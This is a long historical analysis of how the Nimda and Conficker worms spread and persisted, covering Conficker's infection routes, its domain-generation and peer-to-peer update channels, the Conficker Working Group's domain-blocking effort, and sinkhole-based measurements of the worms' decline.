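Most of the security companies that eWeek contacted in the first week thought that Nimda's spread had levelled off. In October, Trend Micro still ranked it as the most common computer virus in the world, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. By November, people on a security mailing list were asking why Nimda's attacks had not declined as Code Red's had. Song (2001) replied in *A Snapshot of Global Internet Worm Activity* that Arbor Networks, a network security company, was still observing roughly 5 billion Nimda attempts a day. Nimda sent each target at least 16 requests, so this figure is a poor measure of the number of infected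 machines. Code Red had also returned in force by then.

Costello (2002), in *Aging Worms Still Crawl, Threaten Net*, reported on 6 May that Nimda and Code Red were still infecting new victims daily. A fuller version of the story, IT World Canada's *Nimda, Code Red still crawling, threatening the Net*, reports that Arbor found Nimda infections fairly level, SecurityFocus described consistent levels of both worms with a small increase in recent months, and TruSecure had recorded a slight fall in infected systems. Trend Micro had received more than 1,500 reports of Nimda in the previous 24 hours.

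Arbor had also recorded about 5 million addresses infected with Nimda, Code Red or Code Red II since September, though over eight months the number of machines must have been much smaller.

In August 2002, Yackley's firm, a medium-sized company with only ten public addresses, received web server attacks of the type Nimda used from 474 different addresses, or about one new attacker every hour and a half. Other worms and people with ready-made tools used the same server flaws, so probably not all 474 were Nimda machines. Even so, connecting an unpatched server was still dangerous almost a year after the outbreak.

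Paxson's slides, based on the Berkeley laboratory's records, track both worms over a longer period. They describe Nimda as "slowly cleaned up" in the months after October 2001, while Code Red came back. In a later part of the record, which includes the Blaster outbreak of August 2003, both worms are endemic. Code Red was endemic despite having only one route of infection and spreading for only part of each month. The laboratory's researchers found that it grew stronger with each monthly return but could not explain why.

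On this evidence, the extra routes did not make Nimda last noticeably longer than Code Red. But the laboratory counted only web attacks, so Nimda could have survived for years in email and shared folders inside companies without appearing in its records. Trend Micro's reports did not depend on web attacks, but they contain only scattered dates and no comparable series for Code Red.

Nimda was also harder to remove than Code Red, which makes its survival harder to interpret. A restart removed Code Red, but Nimda wrote itself to disk and into ordinary program files. CERT/CC advised that the only safe cure was to format the disk, reinstall everything, and keep the machine off the network until it was patched. A worm this hard to remove should last longer even with one route of infection. Even if Nimda had clearly outlived Code Red, it would be difficult to say how much of the difference came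 from its several routes.

SecurityFocus and TruSecure, interviewed in 2002, had a simpler explanation for why Code Red and Nimda survived: people kept connecting new, unpatched systems to the internet. These systems lacked the patch for the flaw that Code Red used and the patches for the different web server flaws that Nimda used, so both worms could still infect them. Nimda's other routes of infection added little where the web server flaws remained unpatched.

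## Conficker: the routes of infection it added

Conficker, which some antivirus companies call Downadup, began in November 2008 with one route of infection and gained others within six weeks. Researchers can therefore compare the worm before and after it gained them, although its authors changed other things at the same time. Nimda doesn't allow this comparison because it had all its routes from the start.

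### Variant A: one flaw, already patched

Variant A used a flaw in the Windows component that shares files and printers over a network. Anyone who could connect to that component could run code on the machine without a password or any action by the user. Microsoft released a patch on 23 October 2008, about a month before the outbreak. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and the Industry Response*, which reprints part of a Microsoft report, says that most supported versions of Windows had the flaw, though it was harder to exploit in Vista and Windows Server 2008. Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran note in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* that the attack could still work on a machine with a firewall if file and printer sharing was turned on.

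Hundreds of millions of computers received the patch within weeks, but Porras and colleagues found dense infections remaining, with the highest density in regions where unlicensed copies of Windows were common and patching was rare. Some careful organisations had also put off patching because they feared it would disrupt working systems.

Enough vulnerable machines remained for a major outbreak. Aben (2009), in *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope*, counted the addresses that scanned CAIDA's telescope on port 445, which the flawed component uses. Before 21 November, the hourly count never exceeded 3,222. That day it reached 114,911 between 17:00 and 18:00 GMT, and on 1 December it reached 145,586, the highest of the year.

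Even so, *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report, Volume 12* (Batchelder, Bawany and colleagues, 2012) describes variant A as not very successful, mainly because so many computers already had the patch. Symantec's *The Downadup Codex* also attributes this to variant A's need to download a public database that matches internet addresses to countries. When the database's owners removed the file from the address the worm used, the worm could spread only slowly, mostly inside local networks it had already entered.

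### What variant B added

Variant B appeared on 29 December 2008. It kept the original exploit and added routes of infection that did not depend on the flaw.

One added route was password guessing. Windows computers have hidden shared folders for administrators, and variant B tried to open those on other machines with a list of more than 240 common passwords. If a password worked, the worm copied itself to that machine. It could also use the permissions of whoever had logged in to the infected computer. An administrator who logged in to clean a machine could therefore give the worm access to every computer the administrator's account controlled, even if the password was strong.

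The patch did not stop this. In Microsoft's *Malware Win32/Conficker.B W32.Downadup.B*, a support engineer describes two weeks of constant calls from organisations with the worm, including some that had patched every computer. The engineer also warns about network drives that many employees share. The worm could copy itself to the top folder of such a drive, and the next person to double-click the drive's icon would run it.

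Variant B also copied itself to USB sticks and other removable drives. It used Autorun, a Windows feature that starts a program, or offers to start one, when someone plugs in a drive. The worm labelled its entry in the menu "Open folder to view files", so a user who only wanted to see the drive's contents could start the worm by mistake. This route reached computers behind firewalls and computers with no network connection, and it also worked on patched machines.

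The two additions worked well together in companies. A Kaspersky researcher told eWeek that internet providers and companies blocked so many ports that a network worm could hardly get in from outside, while USB sticks carried malware inside (eWeek's *Millions Hit with Windows Worm as Infection Spreads*). Once inside, the worm could guess passwords on machines that could not be reached from outside. Nimda had used email to get inside in much the same way.

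In the first half of 2009, Microsoft's products detected Conficker more often than any other worm in companies, but it was not among the ten most common threats on home computers. Microsoft (2009) explained that the worm spread better inside networks protected by firewalls, and that home computers were more likely to install updates automatically. Automatic updates protected only against the original exploit, so the second explanation implies that this exploit still mattered as a route of infection.

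The new routes also made the worm harder to remove. Batchelder and colleagues describe a common case in which antivirus software cleans a shared folder on a server, then an infected office computer reconnects and puts the worm back. After a successful password attack, the worm left a scheduled task that tried to reinfect the machine at regular intervals. Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Win32/Conficker worm* therefore recommends combining several defences: installing the patch, using strong passwords that differ from machine to machine, limiting who can write to shared folders, switching off Autorun, and not logging in with accounts that have access to every computer.

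### Growth after the new release

CAIDA's telescope recorded more scanning from 29 December, but the size of the increase is hard to judge. For that period Aben had data from only a small part of the telescope, covering one in 65,536 internet addresses, so the counts can't be compared with November's.

Other counts show that variant B soon overtook variant A. By late January 2009 Porras and colleagues had recorded 6.7 million addresses infected with B and 4.7 million with A, though B had been spreading for only a month. In early February just under 3 million addresses were active for B and under 1 million for A. In *Where is Downadup?*, a post on F-Secure's blog, Sean (2009) reports just over a million addresses at the company's sinkhole on 22 January, up from 350,000 six days earlier. Some of that increase may be due to changes in the number of domains F-Secure monitored. By then growth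 seemed to be slowing.

Porras and colleagues thought that password guessing and USB sticks might largely explain B's success. Zdrnja (2009), in *Conficker's autorun and social engineering*, also named the worm's multiple routes as one reason it had infected so many machines. The timing of the growth after 29 December fits this explanation, but the new routes may not be the only cause, because B differed from A in other ways that would have helped it spread. It carried the country database inside its own file, so it no longer needed the missing download. That change alone could have restored scanning across the whole internet, which is what a telescope records. B also disabled Windows Update and shut down antivirus programs, so infections probably lasted longer.

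The telescope is also poorly suited to studying those routes. Aben compared it with a sinkhole on 25 January 2009. The sinkhole logged 1.51 million addresses and the telescope 1.27 million, but only 580,722 appeared in both, so the telescope missed more than 60% of the sinkhole's addresses. One likely reason is that many networks block outgoing traffic on port 445, which would keep the telescope from detecting an office computer infected by a USB stick.

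### Microsoft's breakdown by route

More direct evidence comes from Microsoft's security software, which recorded how Conficker had attacked the computers it protected. Batchelder and colleagues analysed three weeks of these records, collected after February 2011, more than two years after variant B appeared. Passwords and the permissions of logged-in users accounted for 60% of incidents, the original exploit for 20% and Autorun for 6%. In the remaining 15%, the worm was already on the computer when the owner installed the security software, so its route was unknown. The figures total 101% because of rounding.

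If the unknown cases are left out, about three quarters of the attacks used routes that variant A did not have. The shares differed considerably between companies and homes, and between versions of Windows:

| Windows version | Companies: passwords and logins | Companies: exploit | Companies: Autorun | Homes: passwords and logins | Homes: exploit | Homes: Autorun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XP | 88% | 12% | none | 46% | 51% | 3% |
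| Server 2003 | 91% | 9% | none | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| Vista | 100% | none | none | 77% | none | 23% |
| Windows 7 | 100% | none | none | 85% | none | 15% |

A Microsoft press release (2012) put the share of Conficker attacks that used passwords at 92%, but this figure applies only to organisations. On home computers with Windows XP, half of the attacks still used the original flaw more than two years after the patch.

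The figures for Windows 7 are the most relevant to the worm's lifespan. Windows 7 came out a year after the patch and never had the flaw, so variant A could not infect it, but variant B could still get in wherever the password was weak. As owners replaced their old computers, the exploit worked on fewer machines, while password guessing could still work on the new ones. Autorun was less useful to the worm because Windows 7 restricted the feature, so attempts to spread that way would have failed.

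The breakdown counts attacks, many of which the software blocked, so it does not show how many computers each route infected. The software counted a password attack when it found the scheduled task that a successful attack created, but it counted an Autorun attack whenever it found the worm's file on a drive, even if the computer was not at risk. One infected office computer could also attack all the others on its network, so a route with a large share of the attacks may have caused a smaller share of the infections. The low figure for Autorun may be partly due to a February 2011 update that restricted the feature on XP and Vista.

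A more serious limitation is that the data cover only computers with Microsoft's security software whose owners had agreed to send reports. They omit unprotected, unpatched computers, which were the most likely victims of the original exploit. The exploit therefore probably caused more than 20% of all Conficker infections.

The same figures give a rough idea of how variant A fared without the new routes. Password attacks made up 61% of incidents involving B, which Microsoft divides into two versions, but none of those involving A or the later variant C, which Conficker's creators installed on machines already infected. Since password attacks made up 60% of all incidents, A and C together can have accounted for no more than about 3%. Yet in February 2009 A had accounted for roughly a quarter of the active addresses.

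This suggests that variant A declined much faster than B. It is the closest thing to a direct comparison of Conficker with and without the extra routes, but two things distort it. The missing database had hindered A, and a machine with B made more kinds of attack, which raises B's share of the incidents. Variant A still had not disappeared by 2011, and 42% of its incidents were new attacks through the original flaw.

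### How the worm chose addresses

The hybrid model by Zhang and colleagues describes how the worm selected targets and does not cover passwords or USB sticks. They concluded that none of the worm's three search patterns, or "modes", would have caused an epidemic on its own, which is still worth checking.

Zhang and colleagues took CAIDA's recording of 21 November 2008 and removed addresses that had already sent traffic to the telescope on 12 or 19 November. This left 430,135 addresses in 92,267 subnets (blocks of 256 neighbouring addresses). They treated each address as one machine that could be susceptible, infected or recovered, and assumed that recovered machines could not catch the worm again.

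They then assigned each new infection to a probing mode. If another address in the same subnet was already infected, they attributed the new infection to local probing. If not, but one of the ten neighbouring subnets had an infected address, they attributed it to neighbourhood probing. They counted the rest as global, or random, probing. By this rule, 84% of new infections were within reach of local or neighbourhood probing, and 16% were not.

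They used these figures to estimate how infectious each mode was. A machine that probed only its own subnet would have about a one in three chance of infecting a given vulnerable machine there within ten minutes. For global probing the chance was 7.7 × 10⁻⁸, or about one in 13 million. An infection lasted 156 minutes on average. Zhang and colleagues concluded that global probing was too weak to sustain an outbreak, that local probing could never leave the subnet, and that neighbourhood probing was extremely slow. In an earlier theoretical paper, *Optimizing Hybrid Spreading in Metapopulations*, they had called an epidemic that needs a mixture of modes "critically hybrid".

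The claim about global probing can be checked with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of machines that one infected machine infects while nearly all the others are still clean. An outbreak can grow only if R is above 1. It equals the number of vulnerable machines, times the chance of infecting any one of them in ten minutes, times the number of ten-minute periods that an infection lasts:

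R = 430,135 × 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ × 15.6 ≈ 0.52

On these figures, global probing alone would have failed. The three modes together, in the mixture the model attributes to the worm, give an R of a little over 2.

However, the result depends heavily on how long infections lasted. If the average were about five hours instead of 156 minutes, R for global probing alone would reach 1. Zhang and colleagues counted a machine as recovered once it had sent its last packet of the day to the telescope. They therefore also counted a computer as recovered if someone switched it off or its provider gave it a new address. Switching a computer off did not remove Conficker, which started again with Windows.

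Later counts also show that most infections must have lasted much longer than the 156 minutes assumed in the model. At that duration, the worm would have needed more than 900,000 new victims every day to keep 100,000 machines infected at once. CAIDA recorded more than 100,000 scanning addresses in a single hour at the start of December, yet Porras and colleagues had counted only 4.7 million addresses with variant A after two months.

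If infections lasted longer, more machines would have been scanning at any moment, so each must have caused fewer new infections per hour than the model's estimate. The threshold would then be somewhat above five hours, but infections lasting several days would still exceed it.

The 84% figure is weaker evidence for local spreading than it seems. With 430,135 infected addresses in 92,267 subnets, about 79% could not have been the first in their subnet, however the worm spread. If a random probe infected a machine in a subnet that already had an infected one, the model counted the infection as the result of local probing, so it probably understates global probing.

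Aben found independent evidence that random probing mattered early on. Because of a mistake in the worm's random number generator, its random probes could reach only a quarter of all internet addresses. Before the outbreak, about 25% of the addresses scanning port 445 were in that quarter, as expected by chance. Between 01:30 and 05:00 GMT on the first day, the share among new addresses rose above 70%. If the worm's other infections had been spread evenly, random probing would have caused about 60% of the new ones, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7. Random probing may have caused fewer than that, because the neighbours of a machine in the reachable quarter are more likely than average to be in it too. The share of new addresses in that quarter then fell during the day, which is not surprising, since local probing can reach more machines once the worm has entered many subnets.

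The model also implies a doubtful scanning rate of about eight probes a minute from each infected machine. In a sample that Aben published as typical, one infected machine probed 12 of the telescope's addresses in 67 seconds. About one random probe in 256 reached the telescope, so this machine was sending around 45 a second. The model assumes that every probe that reaches a vulnerable machine infects it. If most of these probes failed, and failed more often across the internet than inside a local network, the model's estimate of how the worm divided its scanning between the three modes is unreliable.

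Neighbourhood probing also does not fit the claim that each mode would have failed alone. In the paper's simulation, it caused a large but very slow outbreak by itself. The simulation may overstate how well it works, because every simulated subnet had four vulnerable neighbours, while the real internet has long stretches of addresses with no vulnerable machines. The real worm also searched around machines it had already infected elsewhere, according to Symantec's analysis as summarised by Nolan (2009) in *Conficker/Downadup Scanning*. It needed random probing to find many of those places.

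The mixture very probably made Conficker spread faster on the first day, but the model does not show that it was necessary for the outbreak. Random probing alone could have been enough if infections typically lasted for days.

### Infected neighbourhoods

A larger study also suggested that Conficker spread mainly to nearby machines. Shin, Gu and colleagues (2011), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Conficker*, analysed sinkhole records from the first eight days of January 2010, which contained 24.9 million infected addresses. They grouped subnets that had similar addresses and were within about 100 kilometres of each other, then compared the number of infected addresses in each subnet. In 73% of these groups, the subnets had similar counts. When the groups extended over 300 kilometres, the share was 67%.

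They also tested whether a subnet's neighbours could predict if it was infected. A simple program trained on 20% of their sample used the three nearest known subnets to classify the rest with 91.59% accuracy. A network whose neighbours are infected therefore has good reason to check its own machines.

It is less useful for working out how the worm spread. Shin and colleagues called the counts in a group of subnets similar if their variance was smaller than their mean. Because a subnet has only 256 addresses, the counts would meet this condition even if every address in the group had the same, independent chance of infection. Spreading from neighbour to neighbour would tend to increase the variance, leaving some subnets with many infections and others with few.

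Infected computers that changed addresses could also make the counts more even. In one Vietnamese provider's block of 65,536 addresses, almost 62% appeared in the sinkhole records within the eight days. A much smaller number of infected computers could have produced that figure by moving from one address to another. Neighbouring subnets also often belong to the same provider and serve customers with similar computers and patching habits. Shin and colleagues acknowledged both the address problem and the uneven distribution of vulnerable machines.

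Geography may also explain part of the prediction result. China had 34% of the infected addresses and North America only 1.1%, so a subnet's location alone would help predict whether it was infected.

About 99% of the infected addresses in the records were on connections slower than one megabit per second, which suggests that most belonged to homes or small offices. This qualifies Microsoft's description of Conficker as mainly a problem for companies, although changing and shared addresses make any comparison between homes and companies unreliable. Many of the home computers were also in countries where patching was rare, so the original exploit could have kept working there even if the worm had not guessed passwords or spread through USB sticks.

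## Conficker: the update channel and the effort to block it

Unlike Nimda and the single-route worms, Conficker had an update channel. Its authors used it in March and April 2009, while a coalition of companies and researchers tried to block it. The coalition largely succeeded with the older variants but had no comparable way to block the new channel that the authors built in response. Even so, the authors sent no further updates after April.

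### How infected machines fetched new code

Earlier botnets usually took orders from at most a few dozen fixed domains, which defenders had become good at shutting down. Variant A still relied partly on a fixed address, trying every five minutes to download a program from one website. Porras and colleagues identify the program as fake antivirus software. F-Secure's *What we've learned from 10 years of the Conficker mystery* says the file was not there when infected machines connected on 1 December 2008.

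The main update channel had no fixed address. An infected machine got the date from a popular website, such as Google or Yahoo, then used a domain generation algorithm to turn the date into a list of 250 meaningless domain names. Every machine with the same variant generated the same list on a given date. The machine tried the names one after another. Most led nowhere because nobody had registered them, but if one led to a server, the machine requested a file from it.

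Conficker's authors could work out the daily lists of domain names in advance. To send new code, they had to register one of that day's names and put a file on a server behind it. Variant A began checking its list on 26 November 2008 and checked again every three hours. Variant B began on 1 January 2009 and checked every two hours. The two lists did not overlap, so together they contained 500 names a day.

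Researchers soon worked out the rule and could register the names too. The worm's creators had prepared for this by signing their files. They kept the private key, which creates signatures, and put the linked public key, which can only check them, in the worm. An infected machine discarded any file without a valid signature. In *Know Your Enemy*, Leder and Werner (2009) looked for a way around the check and judged an attack infeasible even on variant A, which had a much shorter key than B.

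The signatures stopped rival criminals from sending their own updates to infected machines, but they also stopped defenders from sending a program to remove the worm. Someone who registered a domain from the list could only keep the worm's creators from using it and count the machines that contacted it.

Variant B had a second way to receive code. On the machines it infected, it closed the Windows flaw that Conficker exploited, but it still examined incoming attacks on that flaw. If an attack came from another machine infected with Conficker, B downloaded that machine's copy of the worm and updated itself if the signature was valid. Leder and Werner did not find this feature in variant A, which therefore depended on the domains for updates.

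### The contest over 500 domains a day

Conficker's authors needed only one domain on one day, so defenders had to block every name on both lists every day, for as long as infected machines kept trying to contact them. A similar attempt had just failed. In November 2008 the security company FireEye registered the domains that another botnet, Srizbi, was going to contact, but after about two weeks it could no longer afford to continue, and Srizbi's operators regained control.

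By late January 2009 a small company called Support Intelligence was registering 500 Conficker domain names a day, initially at its own expense. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes what followed from the point of view of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. On 3 February ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI, several researchers and the companies that run the main top-level domains met in Atlanta. A top-level domain is the last part of a domain name, such as .com or .cn, and whoever runs one can block a name before anyone registers it. Conficker's variant A used only five top-level domains, and variant B added three.

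Three companies managed the five top-level domains that Conficker A used, which made an agreement much easier. ICANN waived its fees, and the Chinese authorities agreed to block the domain names under .cn. On 12 February Microsoft announced the coalition, later called the Conficker Working Group, and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of the worm's authors. By then the group had registered every Conficker domain name for the next ten days.

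*Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study by The Rendon Group commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, is the fullest account of the group. It draws on interviews with 15 members, who also reviewed the draft. Much of the daily work it describes was checking domain names that already belonged to someone. Some owners were criminals with other schemes, but others were ordinary businesses whose names the worm happened to generate. One of the names for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, and requests from millions of infected machines could have slowed or stopped the airline's website. The airline pointed the name at one of the group's sinkholes instead.

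Conficker's authors responded with a new variant, which researchers named B++. It appeared on 16 February, four days after the announcement and about two weeks after the Atlanta meeting. It kept B's routes of infection and most of its code. The important change was to the update channel. SC Magazine's *New Conficker variant emerges* reports that infected machines could now receive updates without contacting one of the listed domains.

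The Working Group then missed some of the domains. *Conficker C Analysis* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) reports that variant C began to reach machines infected with B on the evening of 4 March, Pacific time, apparently through the domains. According to the Rendon Group's chronology, the Working Group failed to register one domain on 10 March and another on 17 March, and more machines moved to C. The Rendon Group attributes these failures mainly to human error, including mistakes in generating the list of names. A later passage in its study puts the number of missed domains at three. The extra one may be the domain behind the first upgrades, though the Rendon Group does not say so.

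Nearly a million machines moved to variant C. Between mid-February and the end of 2009, the lists for A and B contained about 160,000 domain names. If the group missed three of them, its error rate was below one in 50,000, but those three were enough for the worm's authors to update a large part of the botnet. In April the security writer Bruce Schneier estimated that 1.3 million computers had C and 2.2 million had A or B, so C accounted for a little over a third of the total.

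The Rendon Group describes these machines as coming from both A and B, but they were probably all B. Porras and colleagues knew of no machine with A that had upgraded. Many machines with B also failed to upgrade, which is harder to explain. Each tried every domain on its list every two hours, so one open domain should have reached nearly all that were online that day and able to connect to it. The worm authors' servers may have been unable to handle so many requests, or the defenders may have closed the domains within hours, but both explanations are guesses.

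### What variant C changed

Variant C, a major rewrite, changed the update channel in two ways. From 1 April it generated 50,000 domain names a day instead of 250, spread over at least 110 top-level domains, most of which belonged to individual countries. It also added a peer-to-peer network for sharing files.

Symantec called the longer list a direct response to the Working Group and thought it practically infeasible to register so many names every day. But the list had a cost for the authors as well. Fitzgibbon and Wood (2009), in *Conficker.C*, found that each machine picked 500 of the 50,000 names at random and tried each of them once a day. Any one name therefore reached only 1% of the machines. If the authors held k names on a given day, the share of machines they could reach was about

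1 − 0.99^k

Conficker's operators would have needed 69 domain names to reach half the machines with C in a day. A single name that the defenders missed had been enough to reach any online machine with B, but it would have reached only a small share of those with C.

A country that refused to cooperate was a much greater problem than an occasional mistake. If the 50,000 names were spread evenly over 110 top-level domains, each had about 455 a day. By registering all the names in just one top-level domain, Conficker's authors could have reached 99% of the machines. The defenders therefore needed almost every country to take part, and they had less than three weeks to arrange it. ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency response with all of the top-level domain operators, and some of its contact details were wrong. Most operators agreed to help, but some would not block a name without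 a court order, which was awkward because the list changed daily. A few said the request would break their national rules.

The peer-to-peer network needed no domains. C also did without the starting list of members that many such networks give each new machine, which defenders can collect and block. Each infected machine calculated which ports to listen on from its own internet address and the current week. Other infected machines tried random addresses and made the same calculation for each to find the right ports. When two of them connected, they compared the version numbers of their files, and the one with the newer file sent it to the other. The receiver checked the signature before running the file. Conficker's authors could therefore give a new file to a few machines and let it spread to the others through the network.

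*Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) shows that the worm's peer-to-peer channel had priority over the domains. A machine infected with Conficker C consulted its domain list only if the peer-to-peer service failed to start or had no file to share. Some members of the Working Group suspected that the 50,000 domain names were a decoy meant to use up their time, but they may just have been a backup, since a second channel is useful in its own right. Either way, the defenders put their largest effort into blocking the less important channel. Porras and colleagues noted that defenders had no equivalent way to stop files from spreading between peers.

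C was also harder to remove. Variant B had already shut down antivirus programs and blocked security websites. C checked every second for security and removal tools and closed any it found. It locked its own file so scanners could not read it, and it prevented Windows from starting in safe mode, which owners often use for repairs.

### Whether variant C could spread

C's authors removed the routes of infection that had made B successful. Symantec reported that C had no means of spreading, and Fitzgibbon and Wood found that the peer-to-peer network had replaced the spreading functions. Porras and colleagues described machines infected with C as former B machines.

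A table in Piscitello's review contradicts the three teams that found no spreading functions in C. It lists the Windows exploit, shared folders, weak passwords and removable drives as ways in which C infected machines. The most likely reason is that two different variants were called C. The table dates C to 20 February, when Microsoft received reports of a variant that it called C and the Working Group called B++, which did use all of these routes. Piscitello acknowledges in a footnote that the labels become confusing at this point. The three teams' account is more reliable because they examined the code itself.

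The Rendon Group reports that more than a million addresses were active with Conficker C in April 2009 and 300,000 to 400,000 in early December, while the count for A and B had levelled off. C's net decline was about 3% a week, more than three times the median rate that Asghari and colleagues later measured for Conficker as a whole. Machines with C should have been the hardest to clean, since it had the strongest defences of any variant. But C could not spread to new machines to replace those it lost, because its creators had given up growth in exchange for a more secure channel to the machines they already had. The March update therefore probably shortened the infection on the machines that received it.

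### The April update

C's code set 1 April as the start date, and journalists presented it as the date of a coming disaster. Most members of the Working Group expected nothing dramatic. Machines with C began checking their new lists of domains that day and found no update. The Rendon Group says that the defenders blocked every domain that day, but this is hard to reconcile with its own statement that some countries considered the blocking illegal. ICANN's staff had also doubted that all the operators would take part in time.

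A week later, on 7 or 8 April, Conficker's authors used the peer-to-peer network. Symantec traced two separate deliveries. One was a new variant, E, and the other was an instruction to download Waledac, a program that sends spam, from a fixed location. The Waledac download came from this separate instruction, although many summaries attribute it to E. Waledac then installed SpywareProtect2009, a fake antivirus program that warns of invented infections and asks for money to remove them. The Rendon Group thought that Conficker's author had probably rented the botnet to another criminal group, since Waledac was someone else's program.

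E again spread through the original Windows flaw, but not through passwords or USB sticks. IT Pro's *New variant of Conficker strikes* reported that the worm had regained its ability to spread. Symantec believed that E's main purpose was to find machines still infected with B. When E attacked one, B recognised the attack as Conficker's and requested an update, and E sent a copy of itself. This could have moved B machines into the peer-to-peer network without using any domains. According to Piscitello's table, E installed itself only where an earlier variant was already present, so it may have added no new machines to the botnet.

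E deleted itself on 3 May, as programmed, and left the peer-to-peer component behind. It cannot have kept converting large numbers of B machines to C for long, because the number of C infections fell over the rest of the year.

| Variant | Routes of infection | Update channel | Defences against removal | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, 29 December 2008 | Added passwords and USB sticks | New list of 250 names a day; updates from attacking Conficker machines | Shut down antivirus programs; blocked security websites | None seen |
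| B++, 16 February 2009 | Same as B | Could receive updates without a listed domain | Little change | None seen |
| C, 4 March 2009 | Removed all of them | 50,000 names a day; peer-to-peer network | Closed removal tools; disabled safe mode | None until April, then Waledac and fake antivirus software |
| E, 7 or 8 April 2009 | Restored the Windows exploit | Sent itself to machines with B | Little change | None of its own |

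Conficker's authors are known to have pushed only the last two versions to infected machines on a large scale. Version B, which made the botnet large, was a new release rather than an update.

### What the Working Group achieved

Nearly everyone interviewed for the Rendon Group's study thought the Working Group had kept Conficker's authors from using the botnet for a major attack. But the interviewees were members judging their own work, and nobody knows whether the authors ever planned such an attack. The evidence is stronger that the group limited updates to the worm. Variant A received none, and the authors got no further code to B through the domains after March. The blocking was still in place more than a year later, whereas FireEye's earlier effort had lasted two weeks.

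The group only partly prevented Conficker's authors from controlling the botnet. In April they could still reach more than a million machines through the peer-to-peer network, and they did use them. The study's claim that the group prevented the author from gaining control is true only of the machines that had not been updated to Conficker C.

Members said their main failure was in cleaning the infected machines. Their descriptions of this work included "absolute failure" and "barely even touched", though one member thought the task had been impossible from the start. In February some had believed that blocking would only need to hold until owners installed the patch and removed the worm. Most owners of the remaining machines did neither. Members later regretted not having approached internet providers more systematically. No one collected Microsoft's reward.

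Blocking a domain did not stop infected machines from attacking others. In May 2009, with the domains for A and B blocked, Symantec estimated that Conficker was still infecting 50,000 machines a day, some of them for a second time. The Working Group therefore reduced how long Conficker's authors controlled the botnet, but had little direct effect on how long the worm survived. It may have shortened the worm's survival indirectly by preventing the authors from giving B a new exploit when the old one became less effective.

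The blocking also depended on people who had other jobs. Several interviewees thought that two or three paid staff might have prevented the errors in March. One described an analysis of the worm's encryption that nobody began, because it would have taken at least six months and nobody expected the coalition to last that long. Some country operators later stopped blocking C's names because of the cost. Piscitello called the containment temporary and concluded that blocking names at the registries does not scale, since a worm's writers can lengthen the list far more easily than defenders can block it.

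### Attention or blocking

Conficker's creators may have abandoned the botnet because it had become too famous. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) summarises an article by the journalist Mark Bowden, who drew on a 2015 paper in a restricted US government journal. Bowden wrote that most experts now attributed Conficker to Ukrainian criminals, who had built it for theft and found that its size made it "too hot to use". The Rendon Group also thought the attention might have scared away the worm's author, who "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest".

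The peer-to-peer network is the best evidence for this view. Defenders could not block it, more than a million machines belonged to it, and it had worked in April, so blocked domains cannot explain why Conficker's authors never used it again. They also had a way to reach machines infected with variant B without domains, but they tried to use it, through variant E, for less than four weeks.

On the other hand, Conficker's authors continued despite a great deal of attention before they stopped. They released B++ and C after Microsoft had offered its reward, and they installed the fake antivirus software a week after the worldwide publicity around 1 April. Variant E contained its end date when it appeared, so they had decided on a short campaign before they could know how people would react to it. The modest payload may also have been their plan from the start, since variant A had tried to install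 fake antivirus software in its first weeks, when hardly anyone outside the security industry had heard of Conficker.

Conficker's creators had also left the update channel idle when it was open. In December 2008 researchers had registered only some of the domain names on Conficker A's list, mostly to count infections, but there is no known report of the creators delivering a file through the rest. The lack of updates through the channel is therefore weak evidence either that the creators were afraid to use it or that the blocking worked.

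Blocking is a sufficient explanation for variant A, which had no other way to receive code, and a good one for most of the machines with B. For C, the authors must have had another reason to stop. They may plausibly have feared arrest, earned enough or moved on to other work. The effects of blocking and fear of arrest are hard to separate, because the coalition that blocked the domains created much of the publicity. Ten years later F-Secure, a member of the Working Group, still considered the worm's purpose unresolved. The weekly schedule by which machines with C changed ports ran until January 2015, so the authors seem to have expected to use C for much longer than they did.

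## Conficker: the long decline after the updates stopped

Conficker's authors sent their last known update in April 2009. A year later Mikko Hypponen of F-Secure called the worm a "headless botnet" and told eWeek that the gang behind it had done nothing for 12 months. But the worm had kept growing. The Working Group counted just under 4.6 million infected addresses, probably in April 2009, according to Computerwoche's *Conficker group says worm 4.6 million strong*. It counted over 5.5 million on 24 July, a figure Internet News' *Researchers* reports from a talk by Hypponen, and over 7 million on 28 October, according to eWeek. The counts may cover periods of different lengths, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but six years of sinkhole records also show growth after the last update.

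### Six years of sinkhole records

Asghari and colleagues obtained the Working Group's sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014. The logs contain 223 million different IP addresses for 2009 alone, many times more than any serious estimate of the number of infected machines. To limit double counting, the researchers counted the distinct addresses in each hour and averaged the results, since few machines change address within an hour.

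The researchers began with the 41 countries that belonged to the OECD or the European Union and added 23 others with many machines infected by Conficker or sending spam. They then dropped India, because of its shared addresses, and Malaysia, where the count dropped and fluctuated for months, probably because networks there blocked traffic to the sinkhole. That left 62 countries. The omission of India is significant because it was one of the most heavily infected countries.

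To correct for gaps left by sinkhole failures, the researchers compared each weekly value with the median of the surrounding two months and discarded the 10% that differed most. They also divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers to compare large and small countries.

They then fitted a curve in two parts to each country. Up to the peak, the number of infected machines at week t is

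K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling that the growth approaches, r is the growth rate, and t₀ is the week when the curve reaches half of K. After the peak, the number falls by a constant percentage each week, as in the tail formula. The fit was close in all 62 countries, with R² between 0.95 and 1, where 1 is a perfect fit.

### Why infections peaked in late 2010

The national peaks cluster around the last weeks of 2010, about 20 months after the last update. A few countries peaked much earlier. Pakistan and Ukraine had nearly reached their peaks when the records began.

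Infections tended to peak sooner in countries where they grew faster. Asghari and colleagues therefore think that infections peaked when Conficker ran out of vulnerable machines, and that an early peak does not indicate successful cleanup. The FBI and police in several other countries arrested people linked to the fake antivirus program in 2011, but infections were already declining by then, so the arrests cannot explain why the decline began.

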